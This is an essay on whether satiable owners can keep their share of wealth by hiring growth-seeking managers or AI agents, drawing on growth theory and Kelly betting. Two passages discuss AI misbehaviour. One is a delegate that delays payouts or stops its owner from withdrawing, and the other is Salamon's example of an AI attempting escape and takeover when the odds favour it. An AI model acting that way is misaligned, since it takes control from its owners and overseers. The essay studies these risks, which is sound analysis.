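# Satiable owners and the growth-seeking agents they hire to accumulate wealth

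## What a satiable owner is, and what it means to hire an agent to grow

Someone who wants a good house, good medical care and safety for their children has satiable values, because they soon reach a point past which more resources add little or nothing to what they want. Values are insatiable if each additional unit of resources always adds about as much as the one before, as it does for someone who wants as many happy lives as possible to exist, or who wants to own as much as possible for its own sake.

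The difference matters when both kinds of owner share an economy for a long time. Satiable owners have little reason to save once they have enough, while insatiable owners keep saving, so over a century or two the insatiable could end up with nearly everything. One proposed answer is for satiable owners to hire a manager, a fund or an AI system to pursue growth for them as hard as any rival does, without changing what they want or how they live. People who write about advanced AI have taken up the idea because machines may come to do most work, including investing, and ownership would then be the main way for humans to keep influence over the economy.

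### Two utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to how good an outcome is for someone. Here the outcome is the wealth *w* that a person controls, in units of $10 million. The simplest insatiable function is a straight line, u(w) = w. A simple satiable one is u(w) = 1 − e^(−w), which starts at 0, climbs quickly and then levels off towards 1. An owner with $10 million has 63% of the utility that wealth could ever give them, and an owner with $50 million has 99.3%. The $10 million unit is arbitrary, and would be smaller for people with modest wants and larger for people with expensive tastes. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* uses a similar function, 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is what capital produces and L is human labour. A person with this function can get up to ten units of utility from what capital produces, and at most one more from other people's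 work, however much of it they buy.

Suppose both owners are offered a bet on a fair coin: heads doubles everything they have, and tails takes it all. For the linear owner, the average result is ½ × 2w + ½ × 0 = w, which is what they already hold. They are indifferent at any level of wealth, and would accept if the coin were even slightly loaded toward heads. The satiable owner with $50 million has a utility of 0.993 if they refuse and 0.500 on average if they accept, because winning would raise it by less than 0.007 while losing would lower it by 0.993.

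If the chance of winning is *p*, the satiable owner accepts the bet only if p(1 − e^(−2w)) > 1 − e^(−w), which simplifies to p > 1/(1 + e^(−w)).

| Wealth | Utility of refusing | Average utility of the fair bet | Winning chance the satiable owner needs | Winning chance the linear owner needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million | 0.095 | 0.091 | 52.5% | 50% |
| $10 million | 0.632 | 0.432 | 73.1% | 50% |
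| $50 million | 0.993 | 0.500 | 99.3% | 50% |

At $1 million the two owners behave almost alike, because a satiable person far below their ceiling wants growth nearly as much as anyone. Satiation therefore depends on how much someone has as well as on what they value.

Refusing the bet does not prove that a person is satiable, either. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an introductory essay on decision theory, uses the term "concave" for a utility function that bends down, so that its holder values extra resources less the more they have. The levelling-off function is concave and has a ceiling, which makes its holder satiable. The logarithm is also concave, but it has no ceiling, because every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. A person with logarithmic utility would also turn down the coin flip, at any odds short of certainty, but would always want more.

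In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), a paper on what to make an AI value, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described some parts of human values as highly "resource-satiable", citing a 2010 manuscript by the researcher Carl Shulman. He contrasted these with hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that total happiness is what counts. On that view, one more happy mind adds the same value whether ten happy minds already exist or ten billion.

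The qualification "some parts" matters because one person can hold both kinds of value. Bostrom proposed giving an AI a utility function with a bounded term and a possibly unbounded one. Take an owner whose utility is 1 − e^(−w) + 0.001w. This owner is content with a good private life but also has a faint interest in, say, paying for as many good lives as money can buy. At $100 million they still refuse the coin flip, because keeping the money gives a utility of 1.010 and flipping gives an expected utility of 0.510. But beyond about $69 million, the next dollar adds more utility through the linear term than through the bounded one. This owner wants growth without the risk of ruin. Many rich people are probably closer to this than to either pure case.

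Ceilings also differ enormously. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon gives the example of an AI that values copies of some genome up to a maximum of *n*. If *n* is small, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of the whole, because a trillionth is enough for *n* copies. If *n* is as large as the universe could hold, it prefers the gamble. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly warns that an AI that could be fully satisfied might still need a solar system or a galaxy.

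The evidence that humans have low ceilings is suggestive but thin. Salamon reported that the writer Posner asked people to choose between a sure happy life in the United States and a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol years (a one followed by a hundred zeros). Most apparently chose the ordinary life. Salamon would have taken the gamble, but expected that a small enough chance, such as one in 10^20, would make nearly anyone cautious. This report is second-hand and concerns lifespans, so it may not apply to money.

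A person's ceiling may also change over time. In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Patel, the economist Philip Trammell imagined a Mongolian of the distant past forecasting a richer world. If the only goods were horses, yogurt and yurts, people would soon have enough of them and spend the rest of their money on singers. But new kinds of goods kept arriving. Trammell was discussing whether demand for machine-made goods would disappear, and he said either outcome was possible. But an owner who feels sure today that $50 million is plenty is likewise judging by the goods that exist now, and new ones could raise the ceiling.

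### Share and level

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel consider a world in which AI and robots can replace human labour entirely. Without strong redistribution, almost everything in that world would eventually belong to those who were richest at the changeover, or to their heirs, and specifically to those among them who save most and invest for the highest long-run return. Someone who has stopped wanting more wealth is unlikely to be one of them.

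Suppose two owners start with equal fortunes, one growing at 2% a year and the other at 5%. After a century, the slower owner is seven times richer than at the start and holds 5% of the pair's combined wealth. After two centuries, the slower owner is 52 times richer and holds 0.3%. The slower owner's level (the absolute amount of wealth) has risen the whole time, while their share (the fraction of the combined wealth) has fallen almost to zero. If the slower owner had spent the entire return each year, the level would have stayed flat and the share would have been under 1% after the first century.

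Whether that counts as losing depends on what "losing" means. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) distinguishes two senses of being outcompeted. Bostrom was writing about a different contest, between "eudaemonic" agents, who keep consciousness and enjoy hobbies, and agents that give up both for competitive fitness. In the first sense, the fitter agents gradually obtain what the eudaemonic agents own, until the eudaemonic agents run out of resources and die out. In the second, the eudaemonic agents live on indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but make up an ever smaller fraction of the population and control an ever smaller fraction of its wealth.

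A person whose utility from wealth has a low ceiling can reasonably mind only the loss of everything. Their utility depends on their own wealth, *w*, and not on other people's. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, calculated how little a satiable population would need from a very large economy. Giving everyone alive $40,000 a year from 5% of world output would require the economy to grow 50- to 75-fold, or roughly six doublings. Once a state is rich enough, they argued, it may matter little whether it gives away 0.1%, 1% or 10% of its output, as long as it gives something. They thought most people feel the same about power, and would much rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives.

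In the 2004 paper, Bostrom was less relaxed and called even the shrinking share a disaster, because the fitter agents would use up space, sunlight and matter that the eudaemonic agents could have put to better purposes. This is mostly an insatiable person's complaint, since it counts every missed opportunity as a loss. Later in the paper, he set the goal as maximising the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, rather than their share, or at least keeping that total above zero. He allowed that property-owning robots with no inner life could do good on balance, by enlarging the total stock of resources even while they shrank the eudaemonic fraction of it. So the disagreement is narrower than it looks, because on his account a falling share is bad when it means that others have taken unowned resources that eudaemonic agents could have had.

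A satiable owner still can't ignore its share of total wealth. Bostrom doubted that eudaemonic agents could, in the long run, stop much fitter competitors from absorbing them and seizing their property, either by force or by getting governments to pass laws in the competitors' favour. If he was right, an owner whose share is near zero risks losing the amount of wealth that satisfies it.

Access to some goods may depend on being richer than other people. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models a household's savings as determining how much of the future AI workforce it will control. Every household saves more to get ahead, and their efforts cancel out. An owner who wants only food, shelter and medicine can stay out of this competition, but one who needs AI labour to guard or manage their property may have to take part.

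### Handing the growing to someone else

The idea of hiring an agent to grow depends on separating things that one person usually combines. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes labour, the values that direct it, and the things those values are about. In his example, parents hire a security guard to protect their children at night. The guard does the labour, the parents' care for their children directs it, and the children are what the parents care about. Parents who can't fight well can therefore still have their children protected, even by a guard who doesn't love the children.

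Most people who work today combine all three roles, since they follow their own wishes and work largely for their own welfare. Under the proposal, AI systems or human managers compete on behalf of an owner, whose values determine what the competing is for and whose home, family and leisure are the things valued. Carlsmith pictures everyone with an AI assistant that makes money, protects its owner and brings back the proceeds for the owner to enjoy away from the competition. He finds the picture odd and doubtful in many ways, but thinks it has a core worth examining. Landlords and bondholders lived by a human version of it for centuries. Even if the roles can be separated, owners may not be able to copy whatever a rival does to gain influence. The further claim that they can is known as the strategy-stealing assumption.

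Bostrom's 2004 paper contains an early sketch of such a delegate, as part of a nightmare scenario. Bostrom imagined uploads, human minds running as software, who hand over one mental function after another to specialist modules, including "executive-modules" that can "scan my goal structure and manage my assets". Those who outsource outcompete those who insist on doing things themselves, and Bostrom feared that this could continue until nobody conscious remained to benefit from the wealth. In the delegation proposal, the owner also hands over the work but keeps both the goals and the enjoyment.

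To keep up with rivals who save more, a contented owner has to tell the delegate to reinvest nearly everything, and then leave that instruction in place. Even if the best AI advisers make all investment decisions, as Trammell supposed, people who persistently save more will still pull away from the rest. The owner growing at 2% in the example above may already have the best adviser and earn the same 5% as the rival, but spend three percentage points of it.

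A delegate may pursue growth without limit because the owner told it to or because it wants growth for its own sake, and the two can be hard to tell apart from outside. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) distinguished final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. Growth is an instrumental goal for a delegate whose final goal is to do what the owner wants. If growth is itself the final goal, the delegate has at best a useful partner in the owner.

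A delegate that pursues growth under orders and one that wants growth act the same way while the owner reinvests everything. When the owner asks for money, the first pays out, but the second counts each payment as a loss. It therefore has a reason to delay the payment, to argue for one more year of compounding, or to arrange matters so that the owner can't ask. This is a difficulty for the proposal, because an owner who follows the advice to reinvest nearly everything will seldom find out which kind of delegate they have.

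A delegate's own wants can also be limited, and one that wants little may be safer to employ. In the talk quoted earlier, Salamon imagined a young AI that could either cooperate for a modest reward or try to escape and take over the universe, with an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance that its makers would catch it and shut it down. An AI with linear utility in resources would attempt the takeover. An AI that the reward nearly satisfies would cooperate, because it has little to gain from the attempt and much to lose. Such an AI looks attractive to an owner if it also grows the fortune without limit on instruction. Salamon noted that the bargain fails if the AI becomes so powerful that its chance of escape exceeds the chance that humans keep their promise.

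The further a legal arrangement moves an owner from direct ownership, the easier it is for growth to continue without the owner's attention, and the harder it is for the owner to change course. An owner who holds shares, land or machines directly and employs a manager to look after them can dismiss the manager and keep the assets. An investor in a fund holds units, and the fund's managers choose which assets the fund holds. A company owns its assets, and its shareholders have votes and a claim on the profits. In a trust, trustees hold legal title and beneficiaries have only a right to benefit, on terms that a founder may have fixed before the beneficiaries were born.

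The form also affects what the delegate can buy. Trammell reported that the share of American corporate capital in private firms, which most small investors cannot buy into, has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. He expected the fastest growth to come disproportionately from such firms, so an index fund that holds every listed company would miss much of it.

Whether a satiable owner can stay competitive this way depends on three things. The first is whether wealth under a delegate grows about as fast as a rival's, after the owner's spending and everyone's fees. The second is whether the delegate stays loyal over decades or centuries in which it does all the work and comes to know far more than the owner. The third is whether the delegate, the courts and the government of the day will honour the claim when the owner or the owner's heirs finally ask for their wealth.

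## What growth models say about whose share of wealth survives

Whether a contented owner keeps up with a rival who spends nothing depends mostly on how the owner spends. Withdrawing a fixed sum each year reduces the owner's share of their combined wealth surprisingly little, but withdrawing a fixed percentage of the fortune eventually reduces that share to almost nothing.

Suppose the owner starts with wealth W₀, earns a return r and spends a constant amount c each year. Wealth then grows at the rate rW − c, and the solution is

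W(t) = (W₀ − c/r)e^(rt) + c/r

The term c/r is the amount of capital that yields c a year. In effect, the owner sets this amount aside on the first day to cover their spending, and it never grows. The rest of the fortune compounds at r, the same rate as the rival's money.

With W₀ = 100, r = 10% and c = 2, the spending pot is 20 and the growing pot is 80. A rival who also starts with 100 but spends nothing has 100e^(0.1t) after t years. The owner has 87% of the rival's wealth after ten years and 83% after twenty, and the ratio then approaches 80%. The 20% shortfall corresponds to the spending pot, which permanently funds the spending of the owner and then the heirs.

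If the owner instead spends 2% of the fortune every year, the first year's spending is the same, but the fortune grows at 8% while the rival's grows at 10%. The ratio of the owner's fortune to the rival's is then e^(−0.02t), which halves about every 35 years, falling to 14% after a century and 2% after two. By the end of the first century, the owner spends about 3,000 times as much as in the first year, which is hard to reconcile with having limited wants.

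The fixed spender's long-run loss is c/(rW₀), so faster growth makes limited wants cheaper. The table keeps W₀ = 100 and c = 2.

| Return | Spending pot | Long-run wealth relative to the rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 100 | 0% (the owner's fortune stays at 100) |
| 3% | 67 | 33% |
| 5% | 40 | 60% |
| 10% | 20 | 80% |
| 30% | 7 | 93% |

If the return is below 2%, the owner is spending capital, and at 1% the money runs out after 69 years. The fortune also has to be large compared with the owner's wants. Someone who starts with 20, spends 2 a year and earns 10% stays at 20.

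An owner whose spending grows needs a larger pot. If spending starts at c and grows at a rate g, the pot has to be c/(r − g), where r is the return. With a 10% return and initial spending of 2 a year, spending that rises by 5% a year requires a pot of 40, and spending that rises by 8% a year requires all 100. A manager's percentage fee works like percentage spending, so a 1% fee halves the ratio every 69 years even if the owner spends nothing.

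### Ramsey's thrifty families and Becker's proof

The fixed-spending owner follows a rule, but economists have mostly studied people who follow their own preferences. In those studies, satiable owners do worse.

Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, asked how much of its income a nation should save. His answer assumes satiation at a highest obtainable rate of enjoyment, which he called Bliss. His rule is that the amount saved, multiplied by the value of an extra pound of spending, should equal the gap between Bliss and present enjoyment. In his illustration, a family gets a utility of 3 from spending £200 a year and reaches Bliss, a utility of 8, at £5,000. If its income is £500, it should spend about £200 and save £300, because an extra pound is worth about 1/60 when spending is £200, and 300 × 1/60 = 5, the gap between 3 and 8.

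Satiable people who are far below their ceiling, which Ramsey called Bliss, should save heavily, and they have no reason to save more once they reach it. Ramsey thought that giving less weight to later enjoyment was "ethically indefensible", and his first result leaves out such discounting. He included it later in the article, and on the last two pages he considered families that live forever and discount the future at different rates. Each family needs some finite income to reach Bliss and some lower income to survive. Families whose discount rate is below the interest rate keep raising their spending until they reach Bliss, while those whose discount rate is above it spend too much early on, borrow, and become poorer. Society ends up in two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

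Many patient families can share the capital in this society because everyone is satiable, and each family stops saving when it has enough. Ramsey did not consider a family without a ceiling, but his equations imply that it would go on saving after the others had stopped, and that its extra capital would push the interest rate down. A family that had held exactly enough to pay for Bliss at the old rate would now fall short. If the new rate were below that family's own discount rate, it would start to consume its capital and move toward subsistence. A satiable family would be safe only if it had a large reserve.

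Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of Ramsey's conjecture for households that always want more. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, set out the assumptions. A finite number of households live for ever, foresee all prices, earn the same wage and cannot borrow. There is one good and no risk, each extra unit of capital adds less output than the last, and one household is strictly more patient than the rest. Under these assumptions, the most patient household owns all the capital in the only steady state, and everyone else lives on wages. Capital accumulates until its return, after wear and tear, equals the most patient household's discount rate, which is too low a return to make saving worthwhile for anyone else.

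The ban on borrowing protects impatient households. As Mitra and Sorger recount, Truman Bewley showed in 1982 that if households can borrow against their future wages, the impatient ones eventually consume nothing.

Becker's result describes the economy's resting point but doesn't establish whether the economy would reach it. In models that move in yearly steps, it may not. Economists have built examples with endless cycles, and one in which even the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital. Mitra and Sorger proved that when time runs continuously, the economy does reach the resting point, and the most patient household owns all the capital after a finite time.

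Differences in patience could take a very long time to concentrate wealth. With logarithmic utility and free borrowing, a household spends a fraction of its total wealth each year equal to its discount rate. If two households' discount rates differ by one percentage point, the less patient household's relative wealth halves every 69 years. If they differ by a tenth of a point, halving takes almost 700 years, and few families keep the same preferences for that long. Andolfatto and Redekop (1998) built a model in which some people die each period and leave their wealth to heirs whose patience is random. In that model, patient people are richer on average, but nobody ends up with everything.

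A delegate under standing orders to reinvest would remove that randomness and make a satiable owner look very patient. The owner in the first example saves 80% of the return in the first year, 97% after twenty years and 99.8% after fifty, because the fortune grows while the spending stays the same. In Becker's model, households lose out if they spend too large a fraction of their wealth, and a person with limited wants doesn't have to do that.

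### The cost of caution

All of this assumed a riskless return. When investments are risky, a delegate also has to decide how much risk to take, so the wealth of two owners who save the same amount can grow at different long-run rates.

A risky asset might return on average 5 percentage points a year more than a safe one, with a volatility (the standard deviation of its yearly return) of 20%. An investor who keeps a fraction f of their wealth in it, and rebalances constantly, can then expect long-run growth at the safe rate plus 0.05f − ½(0.2f)². The last term is subtracted because losses hurt compounding more than equal gains help it. For example, a 50% loss followed by a 50% gain leaves 75% of the original money.

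Growth is fastest at f = 0.05/0.2² = 1.25, where the investor borrows a quarter of their wealth to buy more of the risky asset. This is the Kelly rule, which J. L. Kelly published in 1956. It maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Economists measure caution by relative risk aversion, which is 1 for the Kelly investor. An investor with a relative risk aversion of 4 holds a quarter as much of the risky asset as the Kelly investor.

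| Investor | Fraction in the risky asset | Growth above the safe rate | Median wealth relative to Kelly after a century |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twice as bold as Kelly | 2.50 | 0.0% | 4% |
| Kelly | 1.25 | 3.1% | 100% |
| Everything in the risky asset, no borrowing | 1.00 | 3.0% | 88% |
| Relative risk aversion 2 | 0.63 | 2.3% | 46% |
| Relative risk aversion 4 | 0.31 | 1.4% | 17% |
| Safe asset only | 0.00 | 0.0% | 4% |

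The investor with a risk aversion of 4 falls behind the Kelly investor by about 1.8% a year, nearly as much as if he spent 2% of his fortune each year. Through luck, the cautious investor still has about a 17% chance of being ahead after a century, and about a 9% chance after two centuries.

The problem gets worse as a satiable owner gets richer. The satiable utility function used earlier, 1 − e^(−w) with w in units of $10 million, has a relative risk aversion equal to w. An owner with this function invests like a Kelly investor at $10 million, but has a risk aversion of 4 at $40 million and 40 at $400 million. If the owner judged each year's result by that function, they would keep about $12.5 million in the risky asset however rich they became. A delegate that did the same would put a shrinking fraction of the fortune at risk as it grew, and the fortune's growth would sink toward the safe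 rate. To keep pace, the delegate has to take more risk than the owner would.

Risk also makes a fixed income more expensive. An owner with 100 who wants a guaranteed 2 a year has to fund it at the safe rate. If that rate is 5%, the guarantee takes 40. The owner can invest the other 60 by the Kelly rule, and that part will stay at 60% of the wealth of a Kelly investor who also started with 100 but spends nothing. If the safe rate is 2%, the guarantee takes the whole 100, so nothing is left to invest for growth.

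The Kelly calculation treats prices as given, but in a real market the competing investors set them. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley have studied who wins in such markets since the early 1980s. In the simplest example in their *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008), one of two events happens each period, and traders buy claims that pay out on one event or the other. If the first event happens 60% of the time, a trader who divides their money 60/40 gains on one who divides it 50/50 by about 2% a period on average, so the second trader's relative wealth halves roughly every 34 periods. Prices in this market are an average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth, so they move toward the winner's beliefs as the winner's share of wealth grows.

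Their 1992 theorem covers any rule for saving and investing, sensible or not. If one trader alone has the rule with the highest expected growth rate of wealth share, that trader eventually controls all the wealth. A perfectly rational investor can therefore lose, because they can prefer a rule that makes their share grow more slowly. A higher saving rate can also outweigh better knowledge of the odds. In the 60/40 market, a trader who knows the true odds but reinvests only 97% of their wealth each period loses to one who splits their bets 50/50 and reinvests 99.5%.

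Cautious investors don't lose out in every market, though. Blume and Easley report that if people can insure against every event and the economy's total resources stay within bounds, survival depends only on patience and accurate beliefs, not on attitudes to risk. Roughly, the cautious investor makes up the difference by saving more. The 1.8% figure is based on both investors saving at the same rate, so it is a fair estimate for a delegate with a fixed saving instruction but less reliable for an owner who adjusts both saving and risk.

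In a growing economy, the shape of the utility function matters again. If total resources grow at 3% a year, their formula implies that an owner with a relative risk aversion of 4 would need a discount rate nine percentage points lower than a logarithmic owner's to keep a share of the economy, and hardly anyone is that patient. Blume and Easley point out that the effect would be the same in an economy without risk, because it comes from people's willingness to postpone consumption, which is weaker in owners who gain little from consuming more.

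### Trammell and Patel on full automation

Diminishing returns have limited the power of patient savers so far. In Becker's model, as in most growth theory, extra capital lowers its own return and raises wages. Trammell and Patel, writing in December 2025, explain that a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. In that case, capital and labour are what economists call gross complements, which means that if the capital stock doubles while the workforce stays the same, the return on each unit falls by more than half and capital owners as a group earn less than before. If the return falls by less than half, capital and labour are gross substitutes, and owners as a group earn more.

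The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that capital and labour had been substitutes for centuries, so that accumulation by the rich kept widening inequality. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. Its finding that capital does not easily replace labour is very robust, at least for the United States. They also note that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which would make little sense if labour had not been the bottleneck.

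Full automation would remove the bottleneck. Full automation here means that machines can make every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that capital is abundant. People might still work, and even earn high wages. But robots could build and run more robots without waiting for human workers, so capital would stay useful as it multiplied, and its owners' share of income would rise toward 100%.

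If everyone then faced the same taxes, luck, saving rate and return, the distribution of income would freeze, though at an extreme level. Trammell and Patel suggest a Gini coefficient of perhaps 0.95, on a scale where 0 means equal incomes and 1 means that one person receives everything. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But saving rates and returns differ, and falling returns would no longer offset the differences. In their account the wealth goes to people who meet four conditions:

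- They start out richest, because some of the best investments are open only to large investors.
- They are the most patient, or act that way by saving a lot.
- They invest in the most Kelly-like way. If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, the chance that Kelly-like investors own any given fraction of the world short of all of it tends to certainty over time.
- They are the most willing and able to commit themselves and their heirs to all this.

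The last condition would matter more in a fully automated economy, where Trammell and Patel expect a family that splurges to have essentially no way to regain its fortune. Today, heirs who squander a fortune can earn another, and founders of new companies regularly overtake families with inherited wealth. Under full automation, the entrepreneurs would themselves be machines that somebody owns. Trammell and Patel expect owners to guard against such losses by investing in ways to constrain their heirs, such as trusts and perhaps AI agents that can bind themselves to a policy.

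Three of the four conditions concern behaviour, which an owner can delegate. A satiable owner could meet them, without wanting any of the proceeds, by hiring a manager who reinvests everything above a fixed sum, follows the Kelly rule and resists later changes of mind. The fourth condition is starting out richest, which a manager cannot provide. If an owner of $50 million earns one percentage point less than the billionaires, their wealth relative to the billionaires' halves every 69 years. The essay's advice for people in that position is to take unusual risks and accept that they will probably go bust, which would be irrational for a satiable owner.

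American law generally requires foundations to pay out 5% of their assets a year. Because the payout is a percentage of assets, every 14 years it halves a foundation's wealth relative to that of a rival that earns the same return and pays out nothing, however high that return is. Trammell and Patel call the 5% minimum close to meaningless if returns are many times higher, which is true of the level of a foundation's wealth but not of its share.

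Without a delegate, the outlook for satiable owners is poor. In the interview with Patel, Trammell said he expected insatiable people to save more and so end up with most of the wealth. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, objected that few people want to accumulate wealth for its own sake. He thought most tycoons make money to be admired, and then buy things or build libraries. Patel replied that a few exceptions would be enough, since their part of the economy would outgrow the rest. Trammell added that such people have always existed, but have failed to take over because their children squandered the money or their foundations spent it.

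Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument that relative wealth will instead freeze at the changeover, because everyone will have about equally good AI investment advisers and all fortunes will grow at the same rate. On that view, a satiable owner would keep their share without trying. But if people withdraw different percentages of their wealth, their shares will diverge even with the same adviser. The essay itself considers several ways the freeze could fail. One is that fortunes are divided among children. If a tycoon has four children and each of them has four, every grandchild gets a sixteenth. Another is that some people save more than others. At an early return of 1,000-fold a year, someone who invests half of a $50,000 basic income has $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spends it all has nothing saved.

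### Albrecht's reply

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that returns would stay high enough for any of this. He accepts that AI could make it much easier to replace workers with machines, and that capital's share of income could then rise a lot. But he argues that it would reach 100% only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in every task, or if capital kept growing without limit relative to the workforce.

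Capital can grow without limit only if its return always covers two costs: the reward savers want for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3–5% a year, and the value machines lose as they wear out or become obsolete. The progress that makes AI good at replacing people also makes last year's AI hardware nearly worthless. If depreciation is 30% and savers want 3%, the next machine has to yield 33% a year, however many machines already exist. If scarce land or energy pushes the yield below that, accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70% or 80%.

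Trammell and Patel partly agree. They put the share of income that goes to natural resources at about 5% today, and presume it would rise to 100% if solar panels and robot factories filled the world. They think this is probably a long way off. So the dispute is partly about how long the period of high returns would last, and no existing data can settle that.

Albrecht was writing about workers and capital owners as groups, but his argument also matters for satiable owners. The returns in the first table are net of depreciation. If accumulation stops where he expects, the net return falls to the 3–5% that savers require, and an owner who spends 2% of their initial fortune each year keeps roughly 33% to 60% of a non-spending rival's wealth in the long run. At a 10% return they would keep 80%, but Albrecht finds that high-return future the least plausible.

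Fast obsolescence also rules out passive ownership. Machines that lose 30% of their value a year are worth less than half their price after two years, so an owner who buys a data centre and spends the rent soon has very little. To preserve the wealth, somebody has to keep reinvesting most of the rent in new equipment. Albrecht also thinks the capital tax Trammell and Patel favour would mostly hurt workers, because savers would build less capital in response.

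### A savings race before the changeover

If being rich at the changeover matters so much, people who expect the changeover should start saving now. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, by the economist Caleb Maresca, models how much they would save. In this model, transformative AI replaces all human labour and raises productivity growth to 30% a year. Each household then receives a permanent share of the AI workforce, which depends on its capital relative to the average, raised to a power λ. A household with half the average capital gets half the average share if λ = 1, a quarter if λ = 2 and a sixteenth if λ = 4.

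Maresca ran the model with two sets of forecasts for AI's arrival, one based on the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates and one on the forecasting site Metaculus. With λ = 1, one-year interest rates start at 9.9% with the Cotra forecasts and 16.3% with the Metaculus ones, compared with about 3% when wealth has no effect on who gets the AI workforce. Raising λ to 4 adds only one or two percentage points. Households begin by saving around 80% of output. Without this race for the AI workforce, they would run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be much richer later.

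Maresca calls these saving rates "admittedly extreme" and expects real frictions to moderate them. The households also all have the same wealth, the same beliefs and logarithmic utility, so the model contains no satiable owner.

The model suggests that a high interest rate could tempt a satiable household to lend its money instead of holding capital. Only capital counts toward a household's share of the AI workforce, so the rate would have to be high enough to persuade a household to give up that share. A satiable household that lent its money could live very well on the interest, but it would own none of the AI workforce when the changeover came.

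How much that would matter depends on whether the total amount of AI labour is fixed. Maresca assumes it is, so a household that misses the allocation can never make up for it. Trammell and Patel assume that owners can keep building robots, so a household that kept its savings could still buy in later and would have lost only the growth it missed in the meantime.

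## Why a satiable owner would order growth, and whether owners can match any rival

A delegate that reinvests everything above a fixed sum can keep a satiable owner fairly close to a rival who spends nothing. It is less obvious why a satiable owner would order this. A delegate that faithfully served the owner's wants would put enough money for housing, food and medicine into the safest assets it could find, and treat further growth as pointless.

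Under the levelling-off utility function used earlier, an owner with $50 million has less than 0.007 units of utility left to gain. A delegate maximising this owner's expected utility would reject even a plan to multiply the fortune a thousandfold if the plan carried more than about a 0.7% chance of ruin.

But a satiated owner also gives up very little by ordering growth. The owner has no better personal use for the surplus, so even a weak reason justifies reinvesting it, as long as the money for the owner's needs stays safe.

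### Reasons to keep growing

The most convincing reason for a satiable owner to order growth is security. Suppose a larger share of the world's wealth would raise the owner's chance of keeping the $50 million from 90% to 95%. That increase is worth about 0.05 units of utility, seven times as much as anything the owner could buy. If a larger share makes the owner's wealth safer, a satiable owner should pursue it almost as keenly as an insatiable one.

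Whether an owner's wealth relative to a rival's keeps the owner safe depends on what defence costs. If an attacker has to outspend a defender ten to one, an owner with a tenth of the rival's wealth is safe. An owner who starts with as much wealth as the rival and spends 2% of the fortune every year falls below a tenth after 115 years, while one who spends a fixed sum each year may never do so. If a fixed amount of protection is enough however rich the rival becomes, the owner needs only enough wealth to pay for it, and safety is no reason to grow the fortune further.

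Bostrom described how security could stop depending on growth. Advanced agents might be able to commit permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting others scan their minds. In a general war over resources, the forming coalitions would bid for unaffiliated parties, and members of the winning coalition could never turn on each other afterwards. An owner in that world would need something to offer when the coalitions form, but could stop pursuing growth later.

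A satiable owner might also order growth because they are unsure what they will want later. Forethought's 2025 essay *Convergence and Compromise* points out that as people get richer, their extra spending shifts toward whichever of their wants is slowest to fade. Those wants can be selfish. Someone might value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or wish to own more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival does. A person who has never had more than $50 million may not know whether they have any wants like that.

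If the owner sees a 10% chance of discovering a want worth 0.01 units of utility for every extra $10 million, the possibility adds 0.001w to their expected utility. That gives exactly the mixed utility function from the start of the report, whose holder wants growth without the risk of ruin. Some evidence suggests that people who become very rich do not discover altruistic wants in particular. Forethought estimates that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would yield $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion. They may still have discovered other wants, such as owning more.

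Finally, an owner may care a little about who shapes the future, but wealth helps only if it is available when the decisions are made. If people settle the most important questions within a few decades and the answers last, wealth that takes a century to compound will come too late to influence them.

### The free-rider problem

People who care about the future face a collective action problem that Bostrom raised in 2004. He imagined a million people who all want eudaemonic agents, the kind that keep consciousness and hobbies, to exist in the distant future. Each realises that their own contribution will make almost no difference and spends the money on something else. The eudaemonic type then disappears, even though all of them would have preferred that everyone pay into a "eudaemonics conservation fund".

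Suppose there are N owners, and a dollar is worth p to its owner in private use and c if it goes to the common cause. An owner acting alone contributes only if c is greater than p. If all N agree to contribute together, each owner's dollar brings N dollars to the cause, so agreeing is worthwhile if Nc is greater than p. In an example from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, people value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a good that everybody shares. Acting alone, they spend everything on simulations. If they all agree to fund the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it as they could fund alone, and is a thousand times better off by their own standards.

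The security motive has the same problem. If an owner's safety depends on property law, and the law depends on how much wealth satiable people hold in total, then a single owner among a million who reinvests for a century is mostly protecting other people.

Satiation makes free-riding less tempting, because p falls as the owner gets richer. Under the levelling-off function, p is e^(−w) per $10 million, or 0.0067 at $50 million and 0.00005 at $100 million. An owner with more than about $138 million would rather add $10 million to the common share than spend it, even if they value adding it at only a millionth of a unit of utility. Poorer owners would keep free-riding, and a rich one might prefer to give the surplus to relatives or a hospital.

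### Selling the share for a guarantee

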